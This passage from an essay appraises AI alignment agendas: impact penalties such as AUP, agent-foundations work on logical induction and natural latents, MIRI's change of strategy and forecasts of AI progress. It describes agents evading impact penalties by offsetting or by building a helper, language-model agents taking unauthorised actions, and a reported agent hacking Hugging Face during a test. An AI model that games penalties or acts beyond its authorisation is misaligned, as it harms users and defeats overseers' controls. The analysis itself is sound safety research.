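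Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, said that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. The paper introduced SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. A separate score, which the agent never sees, records how much it disturbs green patterns.

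Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this game with a single auxiliary goal. A small network had learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, and the goal was to make that number large. The results below compare AUP with an ordinary agent with no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
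|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These were good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, although the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained them on. Agents trained with a cruder penalty, which counted changed cells, disturbed fewer green cells than AUP agents in two of the three static tasks but earned less reward. In the task with new cells, they usually earned no reward.

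Scaling up AUP removed much of the computational obstacle but made the method harder to understand. Extra auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight goals worked worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Compared with what?

Every impact measure needs a baseline, and each obvious choice gives the agent a bad incentive. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, whoever causes it. In a gridworld Krakovna and colleagues built with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it.

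Comparing the world with one where the agent had never acted solves that problem but creates another, called offsetting. Suppose an agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction, and loses 2 points for every step on which the world differs from the one where it did nothing. The agent loses 40 points if it keeps the vase safe for 20 steps, but only 4 if it puts the vase back on the belt after two, so it collects its reward and lets the vase break.

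AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, which removes both incentives in the gridworlds. But the agent then has to simulate the future to notice delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks several steps after the agent puts it on a belt. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driving agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but someone has to choose it for each kind of task.

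Some undoing is also desirable. A robot that opens the front door to bring in the shopping should close it again, but a robot that rescues a vase should not put it back in danger. Both robots would be reversing their own effects on the world, so telling the cases apart requires knowing what people want, and the formula was supposed to work without that knowledge. Krakovna's later work, which she discussed in another AXRP episode (2021), defined side effects in terms of tasks the agent might face in future, but somebody then has to decide which future tasks count.

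Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that an agent could also evade the penalty by building a helper. AUP measures only what the agent itself could achieve. A powerful helper would normally increase this, which would count as impact, but the helper could hold the agent back by just enough to cancel the gain. The three attainable values in the crate example would stay at 5, 4 and 6, and the penalty at zero, however much the helper changed the room. Designers could count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but they would then need a general rule for what is part of the agent. Such a rule is hard to write for software that can copy itself or delegate to other programs.

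### Which differences count?

The most basic objection is that there may be no general quantity to measure. One contributor to the 2019 discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* argued that any computer that does something important changes the world enormously. Its heat moves air molecules, which alters later weather. People wait for its results, so they meet different people and have different children. A measure that counted all these effects would forbid everything useful. To ignore most of them, somebody has to choose which differences matter.

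AUP's supporters can reply that it measures abilities instead of molecules. A wrecked factory changes what an agent can achieve far more than different weather next year does. This is a good reply to the physical argument, but the choice of what to measure must then be made through the auxiliary goals. Random goals worked in gridworlds whose designers had already described everything in terms of crates, vases and people. SafeLife tested AUP without such a description. When Turner and colleagues replaced the compressed observations with a random function of the image, AUP reduced side effects only slightly in three of the four tasks. The formula was the same, so its success depended heavily on how the agent represented its world.

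*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also used SafeLife, treats the difficulty of defining a side-effect metric for many settings as a major problem for the field. Even the SafeLife score measures damage to green patterns because the game's designers decided to protect those patterns.

### Turner's change of mind

While Turner was still developing impact measures, he had doubts about using them. In an essay from that time, he worried that if people could build powerful AI but not align it, the first person to set the impact penalty too low or discard it would cause a disaster. He valued the research mainly for clearing up confused ideas about what "impact" means.

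By 2022 Turner had become much harsher. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and said he should have stopped working on it much sooner. A commenter who had also worked on impact measures agreed that they were of little use beyond clarifying ideas, and had moved on too. But Turner also noticed that he had no new specific objection. Becoming more hopeful about a different approach had made it easier to admit that he had little hope for AUP and several other methods. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence against the hard core.

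Turner gave a better reason in October 2024. AUP was a response to agents that pursue a narrow reward and understand nothing else. A robot controlled by a language model would presumably know that "clean the room" does not mean "smash the vases if that is quicker". Turner thought it might still break vases if it mispredicted the results of its actions. He allowed that AUP might one day help such agents recognise when to consult their users, but added that perhaps people could just ask the agents to check in.

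### Agents that email the wrong person

Language-model agents still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as changing the wrong record or contacting somebody it should not have. The rate was 12.8% among runs in which the agent achieved the user's goal, so a test of task success alone would have missed those cases.

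The rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% on the others. By these figures, ambiguous requests made up less than a quarter of the runs but caused more than half of the damage. Turner had pictured agents that understand a request but mispredict the results of their actions, whereas most of the damage here came from unclear requests. Checking with the user first, as he suggested, might have prevented much of it.

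AUP would help little with many of these errors. Suppose a user has two colleagues called Anna, and the agent sends a confidential salary list to the wrong one. Sending it to either Anna changes the agent's ability to achieve random goals by about the same amount. The email to the wrong Anna is harmful because the user did not authorise it. The benchmark therefore tests whether each action was authorised, rather than using a general measure of impact.

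*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reuses part of AUP's mathematics. It keeps the sum of absolute differences from a cautious baseline, but replaces the attainable values with scores from a panel of weaker AI overseers. The penalty then detects harm only if the overseers' judgements reflect it, so the paper keeps the form of the penalty without the claim that it measures a general quantity.

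### Rules instead of a formula

Developers now also describe the side effects they want to avoid in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public guidelines for model behavior, calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. One example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. The document also tells models to default to inaction if two of its highest-ranking principles conflict, treating inaction as a safe fallback, much as impact measures do. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* added that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

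OpenAI revised the document again in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that this followed growing scrutiny after the company disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The new version lists harm minimisation among its five central values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it also makes the control of side effects a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the principle was previously at the highest level, and that users can explicitly override user-level principles. He regrets the change but acknowledges that it may make little practical difference.

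The change makes sense if the aim is to avoid unauthorised effects. A user who asks an agent to delete ten thousand old files wants a large, irreversible effect, and a rule against large effects would only hinder the agent.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and character than on rules of this kind. It lists the severity and reversibility of a harm among the things Claude should weigh. Reversibility was also central to the early impact measures, but the constitution gives no common scale or formula for combining it with the other considerations.

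Written rules work only if the model understands them and tries to follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully do so, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests for measuring how well they do. Impact penalties were meant to avoid this weakness by limiting the damage even from an agent with the wrong objective.

### One quantity or several?

Developers have kept the aim of impact measures but mostly dropped the hard core. Researchers did find that protecting a few random goals often protected others. But they have demonstrated this regularity only in small artificial worlds, and in SafeLife it depended on the representation. In 2018, supporters could reasonably blame limited computing power, but offsetting, the helper and the two Annas would remain problems even on an infinitely fast computer.

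The closest historical parallel is phlogiston, a single substance used to explain burning, rusting and smelting. Later chemists needed oxygen, electrons and energy to explain the same processes. "Impact" similarly seems to combine whether an effect is reversible, whose options it reduces and whether anybody authorised it. The parallel is incomplete because Lavoisier's system could replace phlogiston in nearly all its uses, while written rules cannot replace an impact penalty in its hardest use, restraining an agent that ignores them. Nothing else has yet replaced the penalty for that purpose.

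AUP may have measured a real quantity other than harm. In later papers, Turner defined an agent's power as its average ability to achieve randomly chosen goals, which is close to what AUP tracks, and proved theorems about when the best strategies tend to increase it. He now has mixed feelings about these papers because they treat an agent's reward as its goal. Still, the papers and the penalty from Overman and Bayati are the main reasons to call the agenda absorbed and not simply mistaken.

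To revive the hard core, researchers would need a single measure that predicts human judgements of harm in environments its designers have never seen. One team would fix every part of the measure in advance, including its formula, baseline, auxiliary goals and representation of the world. A second team would then build new environments, such as a simulated kitchen, an office computer and a warehouse. In each, it would choose pairs of actions that complete the task equally well and ask people which action does more harm. Some pairs should separate the size of a change from its harm, for example by comparing a large change the user requested with a small one the user would hate.

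The measure would have to agree with people almost as often as they agree with one another, and clearly beat a count of everything that changed. The second team should also ask a language model to judge the same pairs. If the language model did better, developers would want the formula only for agents whose judgement they could not trust. They would then need to train agents against the penalty and check that its predictions still held, since this training would give agents a reason to look for tricks like the helper. If the first team could match human judgements only by choosing new auxiliary goals for each environment, the agreement would come from the choice of goals, and there would be no general quantity for a better tool to measure.

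## Does agent foundations face an obstacle that can be removed?

An agent could dodge an impact penalty by building a helper, and designers would need a general rule for what counts as part of the agent to prevent this. Agent foundations researchers try to fill such gaps with definitions and theorems.

Textbook decision theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, can learn all its rules, and can't be harmed by anything in it. But an AI system is part of the world it reasons about, and its computer is far too small to hold a complete model of that world. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, called this situation embedded agency.

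An embedded agent has to form beliefs about facts it has no time to work out. If it is a deterministic program, it also has to compare several actions although only one of them is logically possible. And if it builds a more capable successor, it needs a reason to trust the successor's decisions without being able to predict them.

A theorem in logic limits how far an AI can trust a successor it designs. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule. To approve the design, the AI has to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent formal system can prove "if this claim is provable in the system, it is true" only for claims it can already prove. An AI that reasons this way can therefore fully trust only a successor with weaker axioms, and that successor can fully trust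 only one with still weaker axioms.

The agenda's hard core is the claim that people need clear concepts of this kind before they can safely build very capable AI. The choice of mathematics is part of the protective belt.

### Prices for mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent's beliefs about facts it has not worked out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit might reasonably give this a probability of 10%, but that is inconsistent with ordinary probability theory. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any other truth, such as 1 + 1 = 2. A consequence must be at least as probable as its premise, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

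Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this demand with a criterion based on a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Each day a theorem prover publishes more results, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader can be any strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if, across all the outcomes consistent with the results published so far, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

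Suppose the price of a conjecture kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, making $200 in 1,000 swings while never risking more than 40 cents. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle. If a claim and its negation each cost 45 cents, another trader could buy both for 90 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar, without knowing what the claim means.

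To show that such markets exist, Garrabrant and colleagues combined all possible traders into one. They gave each trader a fixed budget and a weight, so that trader number k with a budget of b dollars counts for 2^(−k−b). The most that the combined trader can lose is

Σₖ Σ_b b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars

If any single trader could win without limit, so could the combined trader. Each day the algorithm examines the combined trader's planned orders and sets prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. These gains shrink so quickly that they never total more than a dollar, so no single trader can win without limit.

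Traders must also change their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, no price would balance the orders for a claim such as "this claim costs less than 50 cents today", because traders would all buy below 50 cents and all sell at 50 or above. With gradual orders, a balancing price always exists, and for claims like this one it approaches 50 cents.

From this one criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues proved formal versions of ten requirements for good reasoning, some of which go back to 1950. A logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided no fast method predicts the digits. The inductor often recognises a pattern long before the theorem prover can confirm individual cases. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why: if prices didn't reflect a pattern that a fast program could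 detect, a trader could profit from it. A logical inductor also comes to trust its future self. Conditional on a claim's future price being above 70 cents, its price today is at least about 70 cents. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this probabilistic kind of trust.

These results largely settle what good beliefs about unproved claims would look like in the long run. But Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and one of its limits applies to every logical inductor. No computer program can calculate, for each provable claim, a day by which its price will be close to $1. If one could, a computer could decide whether any given claim is provable by checking its price on that day, because a price that was still too low would show that the claim had no proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide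 this for every claim.

The results also barely address decision-making. A logical inductor has no way to focus on the claims that matter for a choice, and it isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false claim were true. In 1993 a mathematician could explain that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, certain unusual curves would exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything follows from its being false. A deterministic program has the same difficulty working out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take.

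Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a practical experiment but left it for others to try. Researchers could pick a narrow subject and a few fast traders, find approximately stable prices, and see whether the resulting program learned to follow logical patterns.

### Two halves of a run of flips

More recent research asks when two reasoners with different concepts can understand each other. A latent is an unobserved quantity that a reasoner uses to explain what it observes, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

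- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know the latent, one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0. You can work out the latent from either part alone.

H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, and one toss of a fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

If a coin of unknown bias is flipped 2,000 times and the flips are split into two sets of 1,000, three quantities might serve as the latent variable.

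| Quantity | Leaves the halves independent? | Recoverable from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads in the first half | Yes | No, the second half gives only an estimate |
| Whether heads are in the majority | No | Nearly always |
| The coin's bias | Yes | Closely |

If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, each half of the flips typically gives an estimate within about 1.5 percentage points of that. Which side came up more often is easier to recover but leaves out too much. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the halves share nearly 4 bits of information, and knowing the more common side accounts for less than 1 of them.

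The main theorem is that any quantity satisfying mediation determines every quantity satisfying redundancy, because information that appears in both halves has to pass through whatever connects them. For the coin, seeing the second half leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same thing. A direct calculation gives about 0.04, so the guarantee is correct but loose.

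Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two halves but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" part holds because Bob's latent might be the complete list of the first 1,000 flips or that of the second 1,000, so to be certain, Alice must be able to recover her latent from either list.

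Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use these conditions to check whether a concept is likely to survive a change of theory. For example, any ordinary sample of chlorine gives an atomic weight of 35.5, and chemists kept that number after the discovery of isotopes, as an average over them. Lead's atomic weight fails the redundancy condition because it varies between ores, and this was a sign that chemists had to revise the concept.

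The theorem also bears on eliciting latent knowledge, where nobody knows whether an AI's model of the world contains anything that corresponds to "diamond". If "diamond" were a natural latent, an AI whose latents met the theorem's conditions would have to contain that information. But the theorem doesn't show where in the network the information is, so somebody would still have to build a reporter. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the observations, but a very capable AI would presumably predict many things better than its users. And many sets of observations have no natural latent.

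Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing in 2020, deals with worlds too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe fully. The agent works with a set of probability distributions, so a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. It judges each action by its worst expected result within that set. If it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time, it values a bet that pays $10 on heads at $4 and a bet that pays $10 on tails at $3. It would therefore prefer a certain $3.50 to the bet on tails, but not to the bet on heads.

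### MIRI changes course

MIRI's decision to stop supporting this work followed a broader change of strategy. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll the previous autumn, its researchers' median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. The public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI wrote that the field had made little progress relative to what was required, "including at MIRI".

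MIRI considered giving the agent foundations team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's sponsorship, but decided to part ways with the team while praising its "stellar work" (MIRI, 2024). By December, MIRI was saying that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and it wanted governments to suspend frontier AI research.

Not everyone accepted this reasoning. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. A commenter under the January announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists likewise spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. If the estimate is roughly right, slow progress is weak evidence about whether the problem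 can be solved and stronger evidence about how well this group's approach was working.

The work continued elsewhere on a small scale. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with about 35 places. LessWrong's index *Agent Foundations* lists a fellowship run by the research group Dovetail and the launch in July 2026 of AIXI Labs, named after a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Between April and September, Kosoy published three papers on predicting sequences. Other researchers extended natural latents to bell-curve distributions, and Sam Eisenstat developed a related theory of concepts called condensation.

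### Must a theory of agents begin with experiments?

*Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of working without experiments. Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, wants to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as test subjects. He thinks researchers already have the facts they need and lack only the right concepts. His model is Turing, who defined computation in 1936 without running experiments and before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

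The longest reply under his post points out that people and language models are already partly agents. If a theory doesn't explain either, readers have little reason to trust it about more powerful systems. The commenter adds that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may be unusually easy to define. Another commenter responds with the examples of Einstein's thought experiments and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be an irregular crystal. The first replies that these ideas succeeded only after scientists had tested them.

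People inside or close to the field also have doubts. Wyeth (2026) describes the title phrase of *We are confused about agency* as a sign of membership in the community, which usually offers it as a reason to delay AI. He isn't sure that it is true. The LessWrong user IanWS complains in *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026) that some of the work leaves its assumptions unstated. According to *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, none of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer, but nobody has shown that the goal is impossible.

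The steam engine is a good counterexample to Altair's use of Turing. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, more than a century before Carnot explained what limits engines in general. But early boilers exploded, and Altair's case rests on the belief that people could not safely learn from such accidents with powerful AI. That is a reason to want the theory first, though it doesn't make the theory any more likely to be right.

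### Could a mathematical idea recover as Prout's did?

Calculus provides a case. In the late seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz calculated slopes with infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary number but not zero. For the curve y = x², the slope is

((x + dx)² − x²) / dx = 2x + dx

Leibniz then dropped the final dx to get 2x. George Berkeley objected in 1734 that dx could not be both nonzero when mathematicians divided by it and zero when they dropped it. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians rebuilt calculus on limits instead of infinitesimals. Around 1960, Abraham Robinson used modern logic, a tool Leibniz had lacked, to construct a consistent number system that contains infinitesimals. Prout's obstacle had also been a missing tool.

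So a mathematical programme can be dormant. But infinitesimals had given correct answers about planets and pendulums for centuries, which was good evidence that something in the method was sound. Agent foundations has no comparable record of correct answers.

Mathematics can also provide evidence that a concept is right, when independent definitions of it agree. Church and Turing defined computation in very different ways, but their definitions picked out the same functions. This agreement is a large part of why mathematicians accepted the concept as the right one. The ten requirements that follow from the logical induction criterion are weaker evidence of the same sort. But they concern beliefs, and agent foundations has no similarly successful definition of an agent or a goal.

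The best candidate for a measured regularity comes from outside the agenda. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks tend to arrive at similar internal representations, and that children learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests they already had the concept. Natural latents could explain both findings. However, researchers observed the similarity between networks before the theorem existed, and it has simpler possible explanations, such as similar training data and designs.

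### When proofs become cheap

AI has become much better at mathematics since MIRI gave up on its agent foundations team. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes how AI systems now refute long-standing conjectures and solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. If agent foundations was short of people who could prove hard theorems, that shortage is ending.

How much this helps depends on how much of the research time is spent on proofs. A researcher might need ten weeks to choose a definition and prove what follows from it. If proofs take eight of those weeks and AI reduces that to almost nothing, the work becomes about five times as fast. It speeds up by only about a quarter if choosing the definition takes eight weeks and proofs take two.

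The second case seems closer to the truth. Altair says researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. The proof that only natural latents guarantee translation takes a few lines once someone has stated the two conditions. Logical induction needed long proofs, but its central step was to require prices that no fast trader can exploit. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, by contrast, started with the definitions and the statements to prove.

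Collas calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and considers human understanding its real product. The designers of First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, similarly say that most research consists of finding out what the question is (Anthropic, *Roundup Feb 2026*, 2026).

Still, quick proofs can help researchers choose definitions. Someone who proposes a definition of "goal" could have an AI work out overnight which theorems follow from it and which simple programs it misclassifies. Researchers would then spend days instead of months on a bad definition. Some of this has begun. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) models self-sabotage as a game between a person's present and future selves, and its mathematics was developed "with substantial AI assistance". But a definition can yield all the theorems researchers want and still describe nothing that happens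 in a trained network, just as impact measures could work in gridworlds and fail elsewhere.

Agent foundations therefore resembles the ancient belief in a primary matter more than Prout's nineteenth-century version of that idea. The ancient philosophers had no atomic weights, so nothing they observed could count for or against their belief, and better laboratories would not have helped until someone knew what to weigh. Unlike them, agent foundations researchers have proved theorems. The theorems about logical induction and natural latents are correct whatever happens to the agenda, and other researchers could use them, much as engineers kept using Carnot's limit on engine efficiency.

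No rival has answered the agenda's questions, but developers are building increasingly capable agents without those answers. If those systems turned out to be safe, the agenda's hard core would be wrong, but people would learn this too late to use it as a test.

### A prediction about trained networks

The most useful evidence would be a concept from the agenda that predicts something about trained networks that other accounts do not. Natural latents are the best place to start. In September 2026, a post title by the LessWrong user jenny.benedict asked whether abstractions of computational models can "be Tested for Naturality".

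One team could generate artificial documents with several hidden properties. Some could be recovered from either half of a document, as the coin's bias can, and others only from both halves together. The team would match the properties for how often they occur, how much they help prediction and how quickly a network learns them. It would calculate from the data alone how closely each property meets the two conditions, then publish a list of the properties it predicts different networks will represent in the same way. A second team would then train networks of several designs and sizes and measure which properties they represent in the same way.

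If the list clearly outperformed predictions based on frequency, usefulness and ease of learning, the agenda would have its first measured regularity. The teams should then repeat the test on ordinary text, where nobody controls the hidden properties. If the simpler predictions did just as well, the natural latents theorem about translation would still be sound but would explain little about trained networks. That result would not refute the rest of agent foundations, but it would leave the agenda without its most promising link to the systems people are building, and proving theorems faster would not replace that link.

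## Would a late recovery still be of use?

MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations largely because it expected the results to come too late. A programme can be right and still produce results after people need them, so deciding whether to work on it is a separate problem from deciding whether it is right. Even a programme that is probably wrong can deserve a few people's time.

In 1977, the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 2023) describes nineteenth-century chemists who built their research on John Dalton's atomic theory but were reluctant to accept it. One of them, Edward Frankland, did not want people to think he was a blind believer.

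Laudan thought scientists could reasonably pursue a theory that was solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it had started far behind. That rule suits a promising newcomer, but it would not have justified work on Prout's hypothesis in 1901, because a dormant programme solves very little while something blocks it. The philosopher Rune Nyrup treats pursuit as a problem for decision theory, which suits dormant programmes better because a small chance of success can justify work that would bring a large benefit and takes few resources.

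### A rule without a deadline

Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme if they kept an honest public record of its failures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a philosopher's job was to appraise programmes, not to tell scientists or funders what to do about them.

Feyerabend replied that if funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered. But if scientists may continue indefinitely once they have admitted the failures, he argued, the rule forbids nothing.

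Lakatos himself wavered. In a 1971 essay he wrote that people who stuck with a degenerating programme would mostly have to do so in private, because journals should reject their papers and foundations should refuse them money.

An episode from his own circle shows how risky that advice was. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme compared with explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain this, and the environmental programme took the lead.

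Alan Musgrave suggested in 1976 that Lakatos's standard could guide a scientific community even if it could not guide each member. The community should put most of its effort into progressive programmes, while individuals remain free to work on others. The encyclopedia's entry on Lakatos, which Musgrave co-wrote, still calls Feyerabend's dilemma "very much, an open problem" in its June 2026 revision.

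Feyerabend was right that nobody can tell from a programme's record when to stop. But a time limit can come from outside the programme, if somebody needs the result by a certain date. Alignment researchers have such a deadline, unlike Prout's followers, although nobody knows when it is.

### How long the recoveries took

| Idea | Proposed | Decisive evidence | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | 1912 | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor, 1963 | 51 years |
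| Prout's hypothesis | 1815 | Aston's isotopes, 1919 | 104 years |
| The Earth's orbit around the Sun | 1543 | Bessel's parallax, 1838 | 295 years |

The longest wait, for the measurement of stellar parallax, overstates how long Copernicus's idea took to become useful. Kepler published his first two laws of planetary motion in 1609, only 66 years after Copernicus's book. An alignment method could likewise become useful before anyone fully understands why it works.

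More supporters would not necessarily have shortened the other two waits. Chemists could have weighed chlorine for another century without discovering isotopes, which were found through research on radioactivity. Geologists had to wait for surveys of the ocean floor, which navies funded largely for their own reasons.

These cases are not a fair sample of recoveries, because they are famous partly for how long they took. They do show that recovery can take several decades even when an idea is largely right.

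### How much time is left?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes on 50% of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold each year. If the trend continued, today's longest horizon of about 27 hours would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, within a year.

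The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that would move a forecast date by only about four months.

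A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him on this point. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But that was double the March estimate of 23%, so agents are improving quickly at real work too.

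Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects AI systems to begin improving themselves explosively in 2027. It adds that most people in the AI safety community think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a good plan should not depend on having time beyond 2027, but should still work if the crucial events come later.

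A simple model shows how much the date matters. Suppose that an agenda is going to recover and has the same chance of doing so every year, and that the deadline also has the same chance of arriving every year. If the average wait for recovery is W years and the average time to the deadline is D years, then

P(in time) = D / (D + W)

| Average wait | Deadline in 2 years | Deadline in 5 years | Deadline in 20 years |
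|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 51 years (continental drift) | 4% | 9% | 28% |
| 104 years (Prout) | 2% | 5% | 16% |

Slowing AI development would therefore help slow agendas proportionally more than fast ones. Moving the deadline from five years to twenty doubles the chance that an agenda with a ten-year wait recovers in time, and more than triples it for one with a wait as long as continental drift's.

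### Will AI researchers shorten the wait?

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI hopes by March 2028 to build an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment. If AI made alignment research four times as fast, a 51-year wait would shrink to about 13 years, and the chance of recovering before a deadline five years away would rise from 9% to 28%.

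But the same tools speed up work on more capable AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If AI halves both the wait for a recovery and the time to the deadline, the chance of recovering in time stays the same. AI improves the odds only if it speeds up alignment research more than it brings the deadline forward.

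A late recovery seems most likely to be of use where experiments have clear scores. ARC can compare its estimators with sampling, and SAE researchers can count how many planted features a new method recovers. Agendas that need better concepts may gain less from AI help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI-produced proofs help agent foundations only after someone has chosen good definitions.

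An agenda that people leave now could still give later AI researchers a head start. The honest record that Lakatos called for would help them by listing what earlier researchers had tried and why it failed. ARC's counterexamples have already served this purpose for the researchers who built natural language autoencoders.

### How many people should keep working on it?

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members between competing approaches. He called this the division of cognitive labour. It may be best for some scientists to work on an approach even when everyone agrees it is the less promising one.

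Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches. Approach A has an 80% chance of being sound and approach B a 30% chance, independently of each other. If an approach is sound, each person working on it has a 50% chance of solving the problem.

| People on A | People on B | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 84.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 84.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 84.0% |

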